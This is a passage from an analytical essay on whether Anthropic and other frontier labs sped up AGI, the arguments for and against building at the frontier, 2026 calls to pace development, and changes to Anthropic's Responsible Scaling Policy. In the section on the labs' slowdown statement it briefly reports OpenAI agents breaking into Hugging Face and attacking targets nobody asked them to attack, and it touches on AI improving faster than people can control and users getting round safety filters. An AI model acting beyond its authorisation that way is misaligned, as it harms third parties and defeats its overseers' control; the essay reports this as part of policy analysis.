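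Habryka estimated that timelines had shortened by 8–16 weeks. He expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and guessed that each dollar would shorten timelines three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. When the user numbers came out, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

GPT-4's release, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's, gives a rough check on these figures. If GPT-4 would have alarmed rivals just as much without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT gave them a head start of about 15 weeks and probably brought AGI forward by less than that. Habryka's upper figure would then be too high. But GPT-4 might have caused much less excitement without a popular chatbot to put it in.

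Habryka worried more about new competitors than about lost weeks, and thought regulation would be harder to pass with Google and Microsoft both committed to the AI race. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves, and that a sudden wave of impressive AI would make the public more willing to support regulation.

### Claude 3 and a three-month guess

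Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and its largest version scored higher than GPT-4 on tests. Some people thought the release broke an assurance. Separately, critics feared that it would shorten timelines by making OpenAI hurry to regain its lead.

The evidence that deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk is weak. In an informal LessWrong poll, many users disagreed that it had. One participant blamed Anthropic for driving an arms race but did not think this release had added much. Another thought the published scores exaggerated Claude 3's lead and that the release was therefore less dangerous than it looked.

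A third participant guessed that Claude 3 would bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3 came out, and GPT-5 in August 2025, but we can't tell from these dates when it would have released either model without Claude 3.

As an illustration, suppose the guess was correct and a quarter of the speed-up lasts until AGI:

3 months × 1/4 = 0.75 months, or about three weeks

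Nobody has measured that quarter, and the result depends entirely on it. If none of the speed-up lasts, Claude 3 had no effect on the date of AGI, and if all of it lasts, AGI arrives three months sooner. The commenter tentatively expected the effect to grow over time, because each release attracts investment in computing power and everything built on it. If the three-month speed-up grew by half, AGI would arrive four and a half months sooner.

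If AGI is three years away, the whole field of safety research would have to go about 2% faster to make up for three lost weeks, and about 14% faster to make up for four and a half lost months.

### Were Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists"?

In the same 2025 essay, Ellen argued that Anthropic's founders had acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists", because they repeatedly chose to speed up AI and gave safety reasons that did not hold up. Ellen considered two of these choices so harmful that nothing else the founders did could make up for them: scaling up GPT at OpenAI, and founding a safety company that then competed on capabilities.

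Ellen has more evidence about the first choice. The GPT team increased the computing power behind its models about 10,000-fold in three years. According to Ellen, no other company was ready to train on text at that scale, and Google had avoided copyrighted material. Ellen also cited the journalist Karen Hao, who argued in a book about OpenAI that Chinese companies would not have taken this approach on their own. If OpenAI had scaled up more slowly, Microsoft might not have made the $1 billion investment that helped pay for GPT-3. Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle had removed most of the obstacles.

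The evidence that Anthropic shortened timelines is weaker. Ellen listed features that Claude had before ChatGPT did, but conceded that none was a major advance on the state of the art. The charge therefore depends mostly on how much competition from Anthropic made other labs hurry, which is as hard to measure for the company as a whole as for Claude 3.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not have time for a detailed rebuttal. Jaan Tallinn repeated the point that venture firms would have funded Anthropic anyway, which is more a defense of its investors than of its founders. Another reader found the word "accelerationist" misleading because it suggested either the online effective accelerationism movement or a wish to hasten society's collapse, and neither seemed to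 motivate most people at Anthropic.

One reader accepted that Amodei's circle had significantly shortened timelines but thought this was for the best. Had companies scaled up language models later, the reader argued, they would have had faster chips and progress would have been more sudden. Ellen answered that the race after ChatGPT had increased investment in chips. The reader agreed that this had advanced AI chips but still preferred that AI arrive earlier and more gradually.

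Ellen's verdict rests partly on the belief that nobody can keep AGI under control in the long run, so Ellen gives almost no weight to Anthropic's safety research. On that view, any speed-up is a pure loss. People who think the research is valuable need to know how large the speed-up was. "A few years" is a guess about how much sooner a chatbot arrived, and the labs may have brought AGI forward by much less. Still, Google's hesitation is a good reason to doubt that somebody else would have scaled up language models just as soon.

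### METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026

The best evidence about any lab's current pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. It examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

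METR based this partly on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at that pace, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its old trend.

METR's access to unreleased models made a large difference. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and including them makes that much harder to argue.

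Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants, but there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

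In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day, but said this almost certainly overstated their gain in productivity.

A large speed-up in engineering can produce only a small speed-up in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an estimate from early 2026, put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times but the speed-up in overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of researchers' work, and they also need computing power for experiments. In addition, better algorithms account for only perhaps 60–80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

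METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. However, METR thought its estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

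Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's roughly 100-page report, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR takes no payment from the labs but relies on them for access to models. Its team had some internal disagreements about the findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

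### One fast lab and the whole field

METR's assessment led many people to shorten their timelines, according to Mowshowitz. He quoted the writer Benjamin Todd, who had extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research. Todd projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

These dates are close to an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, which expected AI to start improving itself rapidly in 2027 and to reach superintelligence by early 2028, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up METR found had come several months earlier than in that scenario. Todd's projection and METR's assessment both rely on Anthropic's data, so the projection does not independently confirm METR's findings. Forecasts like these also show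 only when forecasters expect AGI. Forecasters can come to expect it sooner without evidence that any particular lab sped it up.

Some evidence suggests that the whole field has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in 2024, so the speed-up did not originate with Anthropic.

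Total figures for the field can also mislead, because they can accelerate even when no company is growing faster than before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of revenue, which had been growing three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and tenfold at Anthropic. At those rates, their combined revenue would grow about fourfold in a year if Anthropic started with a tenth of it, and nearly sevenfold if Anthropic started with half.

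A faster lab brings AGI closer only if it builds AGI before anyone else would have, or helps other labs go faster. If it starts behind, its extra speed may only help it catch up. Anthropic could speed up its competitors by selling them its models. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that many Google DeepMind researchers may already be using Claude, which would speed them up more than Google's models alone could.

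Anthropic has said that stopping on its own would change which company leads but achieve nothing broader, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. The close race in late 2026 supports this. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If Anthropic stopped now, the best available models might not be much worse for long. But OpenAI might not have come so far by 2026 without five years of competition from Anthropic.

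## What is the case for building at the frontier, and how do critics answer it?

Defenders of building at the frontier believe that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be among those who build it. They also argue that safety research needs the strongest models, that building sooner makes progress more gradual, and that a leading lab can influence its rivals and the law. Critics reply that the labs have rarely met the conditions these arguments depend on, such as keeping a lead and then using it to work on safety. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic began calling for the whole industry to slow down. In doing so they conceded part of the critics' case, but their calls don't settle what each company will do if the others refuse.

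### If powerful AI is coming anyway

Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he answered people who had asked him whether AI was worth the risk by arguing that the risk is not fixed. He thought developers could change it through how they train a model, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they are willing to hold it back. If many organisations can build AI, a careful one that stays out gives up its chance to influence the risk in these ways.

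In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander worked out a more demanding version of the argument, guessing at OpenAI's reasoning. Suppose a careful lab is two years ahead of the careless ones, so it can slow down for two years before they catch up. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years with chatbots, while waiting until AI is about to become dangerous would give them two more years with the systems that matter. The lab should therefore go at full speed now and slow down later.

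Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's breakthroughs. The lab would also have to give up its lead just when it was worth the most money. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he allowed that a company that cares about alignment has a reason to reach the dangerous point before one that doesn't. But he called this academic for now, because nobody knew how to align such a system.

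Even if powerful AI is coming anyway, Google's early hesitation over language models suggests that it might come years later without the safety-minded labs.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so nobody could study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers according to written principles. Researchers need to see how well such methods work as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models were very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it.

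The company admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off. Its research must not speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". It said it generally did not publish capability research. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research until the best public models were closer to it in capability.

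Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the safety problem is. It described three possibilities and what it would do in each:

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques are already close to sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social upheaval. Anthropic's choices matter less, and it might turn to helping policymakers.
- **Intermediate:** a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them.
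- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system more capable than people. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that governments and others could stop anyone from building one.

The case for a frontier lab is strongest in the intermediate scenario. In the optimistic scenario the lab has less harm to prevent, and in the pessimistic one every larger model brings the world closer to a system nobody can control. Anthropic acknowledged that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, in which case the evidence could come too late. It promised to act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with training ever larger models.

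There is also a risk that almost any commercial success comes to count as good for safety. *The Checklist*, a plan written from inside Anthropic, treats a shortage of computing power or a failed training run as a threat to safety work, because that work depends on access to frontier technology.

Researchers gain less from a new model when they still have much to learn from the last one. In 2023 the alignment researchers Alexander talked to already had enough work studying existing systems. One told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Amodei has since come close to agreeing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This partly supports Anthropic's earlier work, since somebody had to build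 those models, but it weakens the argument for hurrying to the next generation. Researchers could also have learned much the same from a lab that stayed a few months behind.

### Overhang and shorter timelines

Sam Altman argued in 2023 that AGI might be safer if it came soon. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many of the company's staff thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. He expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier and to leave a smaller overhang of unused computing power.

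*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an AGI that arrived early would have less room to leap ahead, because there is probably less spare computing power now than there will be later. Chips improve, and somebody might suddenly provide far more money. A ban on large training runs would increase the spare computing power if companies kept buying chips. The argument also assumes that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, since building AGI early gives up some of the latter to gain more of the former.

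In Alexander's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 might discover efficient methods that people had missed and quickly raise its IQ to 1,000 without anyone noticing. If people had already found those methods, the AI would need much bigger computers to do this, and those take time to build and are hard to hide.

Anthropic's own figures allow a rough check on the size of the overhang. In *Core views on AI safety* it recalled that the computing power behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, with a doubling time seven times faster than Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement. Suppose every developer stopped training for a year. If purchases of computing power continued to follow the old trend, developers could restart with ten times as much as before. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, the increase would be

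10^(1/7) ≈ 1.4 times

Most of the possible overhang therefore comes from spending, and investors spend more when AI looks more promising. Capability work can use up today's spare computing power but lead to more of it later, because each impressive model is a reason to build more data centres.

Investment since 2023 fits this worry. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion into data centres over four years. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in one round to expand its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Defenders can reply that chips in use are not an overhang, and labs use most of theirs as soon as they arrive. But a company can switch chips from serving customers to training, or to running AI systems that do research, as soon as someone finds a better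 method. The overhang argument therefore gives good reason to restrict chip purchases during any pause, but little reason for a lab to raise more money.

The world seems to have got the short timelines Altman hoped for, but the acceleration METR found at Anthropic puts the slow takeoff in doubt. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

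His other hope, that coordination would be easier, assumes fewer organisations can build AGI if it comes early. Having few leading American companies does help, since three chief executives can agree on something in public over a weekend. But a lab's products also help competitors catch up. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used 151 million exchanges with Claude to try to copy its abilities, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026).

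### Can a careful lab set the rules?

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The idea is that if Anthropic shows a careful developer can succeed commercially, competitors will have to compete on safety too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he described the years since he left OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab. His first example was Anthropic's early investment in working out what happens inside AI models.

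The strategy had a visible success in September 2026. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. But rivals can copy a promise more easily than a practice, and they have also copied each other's haste. Critics quoted by TheWrap objected that the rules Amodei wanted would secure Anthropic's position and hold back smaller competitors. Such rules could still make people safer, but lawmakers have reason to discount advice from a company that would profit from the rules it recommends.

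The more troubling reply is that a careful lab makes building AI look acceptable. Alexander suggested why in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community", where everyone went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg got bored with protesting and became a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, although many people in it believed that unaligned AI could end the world and that delaying it was the best hope.

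Critics argue that a careful lab's good conduct does part of the harm, because it protects the whole industry from disapproval. An engineer who would be ashamed to work for a reckless company can take a job at one with a respected safety team. A legislator who hears that the people most afraid of AI are building it may conclude that the danger is remote. Defenders answer that prestigious AI companies would exist anyway, with fewer worried people inside them, and that the public listens to warnings from insiders. Nobody has measured either effect. The contradiction between fearing AI and building it has at least become widely known. WPXI reported that on the day Anthropic went public, a protester outside its offices carried the words "I urge you to urge me to stop", a line from a television sketch about Amodei.

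### Alexander and Grace on slowing down

Alexander did not conclude that people should treat the labs like oil companies, and his essay gave reasons against it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts summarised and answered those reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Alexander feared that pressure from the AI-safety community would mostly slow the more careful American companies, so that reckless developers would develop advanced AI first. He thought worldwide coordination looked extremely hard, and he worried about turning on friends at the labs whose goodwill helped to ensure that people there took safety seriously.

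They disagree partly about facts. Grace did not think economic pressure makes technologies unstoppable. People have held back nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans, and countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions without a treaty. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that societies can delay even very valuable technologies, but also that excessive caution can do harm.

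She also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race at all. In one of her examples, each of two players chooses whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 units instead. A player can expect the following:

| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
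|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. With Grace's other numbers, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, where p is the chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 45%. Building in response to a rival is worthwhile until p reaches 90%. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 units, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Players who think the danger is small will race anyway, so the disagreement is often about the size of p.

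Grace and Alexander also disagreed about strategy. Grace objected to calling a push for caution a "defection" against AI researchers, since many of them share the fear and none has a right to endanger everyone else. She asked who "we" meant, because people outside the AI-safety community could press for a slowdown even if its members preferred to stay friendly with the labs. She added that many coordinated behaviours depend on stigma rather than treaties. If she is right, critics have more reason to worry that careful labs make building frontier AI respectable.

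She was particularly sceptical about the value of having careful people in the room where AI gets built. The usual argument for AI risk is that a superhuman system will not have acceptable values, in which case it matters little who switches it on. But she added that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

Grace did not expect regulators to need much expertise, since clumsy rules slow things down every day. A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, a later LessWrong post, made the good counterpoint that red tape might slow safety research even more than capability research. A reply to Alexander's comparison, also called *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, proposed imitating the people who develop alternative energy by working directly on disease or abundant power, without accepting that AGI is inevitable.

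Alexander later moved closer to Grace on some of these questions. By 2023 he was comparing OpenAI to an ExxonMobil that promises to become responsible once climate change gets serious. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argued that safety rules would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises his reasons, which were that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China and that the rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. These reasons address the fear that modest regulation would make the United States lose to China, but they do not apply to a slowdown lasting years.

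### Carlsmith's middle position

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, published an essay on restraint in 2026, speaking only for himself. He argued that if people sometimes need more time to make AI safe, then anyone who rules out slowing down is in effect planning to die in those cases. He wanted the world to be able to slow AI development when safety requires it, which he called "building the brakes".

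Like Grace, Carlsmith thought people too readily assume that rivals must race. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If it is not, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may outweigh anything you would gain by winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for hares if they expect the others to leave. Announcing that the other side is sure to cheat can help to make it true. But he warned that a country whose leaders do not believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does.

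A lab acting alone can slow down until its rivals catch up, which gains only as much time as its lead, or it can drop out of the race and continue safety research from behind. Neither option stops the other labs, so Carlsmith put more hope in domestic regulation. He thought the state should make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party has certified its safety case, with at least as much detail as for nuclear power or commercial flight.

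He was less hopeful about international agreements. Governments have some leverage because advanced chips come from a specific supply chain, and for the same reason the number of competitors need not keep growing. But a worldwide regime could concentrate dangerous amounts of power, give authoritarian governments an advantage, or create an overhang. He thought that as people learn more, these drawbacks might sometimes outweigh the benefits even if serious risk remains. He also disagreed with campaigners who want the AI-safety community to give up technical research and work almost entirely on restraint.

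### The labs ask to slow down together

In January 2026 Amodei was still putting much of his effort into resisting calls to stop. *The Adolescence of Technology* criticised "doomerism" and said that some of the least sensible voices had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that readers should already have taken Anthropic's commitment to racing into account.

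The language changed that summer, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On July 28, employees of the frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

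A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total reached 1,224 by the next day and later, according to Willison, 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's.

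The signatories asked for a way to slow automated research but did not call for a slowdown, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. That allowed people with very different views to sign. One OpenAI researcher said labs must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague said he was not in favour of stopping.

Mowshowitz called the open letter the most important in years and defended its vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it was still too soft. He complained about the opening line, in which the signatories said AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large.

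Six weeks later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which models learn from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. But he also told readers that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs "more viable", according to Calcalist.

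Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation. He wrote that two developments had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough: AI was starting to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment. He did not want to halt training. He proposed three steps:

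1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

### What "slow together, not alone" commits a lab to

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of Amodei's steps. Its evaluators would get office passes and company laptops, and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, according to Qubit. Anthropic could still redact sensitive security, legal or business information. This exception can be large, as the heavy redactions in METR's report that November showed. Evaluators can reveal whether a lab is keeping its promises, but they do not slow the lab down.

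A lab that promises to slow down if others do commits itself to very little unless it specifies its terms. Without them, each company can wait for the rest and blame them for the delay. To make the offer credible, a lab would have to say how much it would slow down, which rivals would have to join, and what evidence of their compliance it would accept. OpenAI at least suggested a condition under which it would step aside in its 2018 charter.

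The labs would also have to agree on what to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because labs can use unreleased models to build better ones.

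Amodei's position on China limits how long a slowdown could last. He said American companies should slow only as far as their lead allows, and he wanted to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips from China. Without an agreement with China, a six-month lead would let American labs delay a dangerous capability by at most six months. To gain Amodei's "extra year or two", they would need a lead of that length or a deal with China, and he was sceptical about a deal.

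Companies cannot do all of this by themselves, since competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop products. A lab that is serious about slowing down alongside its rivals therefore has to support laws that would bind it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. Before the 2026 statement, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already proposed that labs stop together, with pauses linked to tests for dangerous capabilities.

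A lab still has to decide what to do alone. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 showed that a company can stop some of its training without waiting for anyone. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally that February, but when its shares began trading in November, Amodei said it would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Taken literally, this would oblige Anthropic to wait even if OpenAI and every Chinese lab went ahead. On the same day, he compared recent progress to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now go at 200, and said Anthropic might choose 90, which would still be 50% faster than before.

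## Has Anthropic kept the commitments that won it support?

Anthropic has kept some of the commitments that won it support, but it has given up two that mattered greatly to the AI-safety community. It no longer tries to stay behind the leading labs, and in February 2026 it withdrew a written promise to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Defenders say the company never formally promised to stay behind, and that pausing alone might leave the world less safe. Critics say people joined, funded and defended Anthropic because of assurances it dropped once they became hard to keep.

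The evidence is much better for some commitments than for others. Anthropic published its safety policy and described its trust publicly, so anyone can compare what it wrote with what it did. The evidence for the assurance about staying behind is mostly people's memories of private conversations with Dario Amodei.

### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

People usually quote the assurance as a promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic's public statements were vaguer. One early statement was that the company shouldn't race ahead, build far bigger models than other organisations or stir up excitement about them, but should build what its safety work needed. That statement of intent doesn't rule out selling the best model on the market.

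Some people heard something firmer in private. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the first funding round, talked to Amodei and came away believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI closely, formed a similar impression after talking to Amodei at length in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would give customers only its second-best models until a competitor released one as strong.

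Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, published the essay *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* in late 2025. In it, he reported that Nishad Singh of FTX, another early investor, had understood Amodei in the same way, and that Anthropic's leaders had told prospective employees much the same thing.

Anthropic's first releases fitted this account, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version outperformed its peers on most common tests. When a LessWrong writer later raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees, some said that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, only roughly what the company was trying to do at the time.

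The writer considered explanations ranging from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying to them. The writer thought even careless wording would be serious from someone raising huge sums to build dangerous technology. Three similar accounts make a simple misunderstanding less likely, but all three rely on memory, and Singh's became public only through Samin.

A lot depends on what "meaningfully" means. GPT-4 had been available for a year when Claude 3 overtook it, and there is little evidence that Claude 3's release made rivals hurry much, so one can argue that the advance was small. But nobody had said how large an advance would count, or who would decide. Anthropic also advertised Claude 3 as the best model, which an investor who expected it to sell second-best models would not have expected.

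In October 2026 Amodei answered a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode, in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead" by keeping its Mythos models from general release between February and June. He also said he had repeatedly learned that a careful company has far more influence over its rivals when it is at the frontier. He may well be right, and holding Mythos back looks a lot like the restraint that early supporters expected. But staying at the frontier to gain influence is a different strategy from the one Moskovitz thought he was funding, and critics reasonably ask why Anthropic never told its early backers plainly that it had changed its mind.

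### The Responsible Scaling Policy up to 2025

By the time of the Claude 3 dispute, some staff thought a written policy had replaced informal restraint. In March 2024, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had come from MIRI, described the strategy as writing commitments that would keep Anthropic from contributing to catastrophic risk, then scaling up only within them. This made the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) much more important to anyone deciding whether to trust Anthropic.

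Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training".

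Anthropic passed the first real test of the policy. In May 2025 its evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) said the RSP had pushed it to develop those filters and that the cost had been reasonable. It also pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP.

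Samin complains that Anthropic was meanwhile loosening the policy without saying so. Later versions dropped a promise to plan for a pause and a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. Anthropic's changelog supports him, because the October 2024 entry mentions neither removal. The company acknowledged the second removal in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels and that the rule added needless complexity.

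A week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. The company did record this change. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but because Anthropic changed the standard days before it first applied, the company will struggle to convince outsiders that the standard constrains it.

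### Dropping the promise to pause alone

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now thought this could backfire, because if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

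Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results were.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
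- One company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, and judged it "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its rivals pressed ahead.

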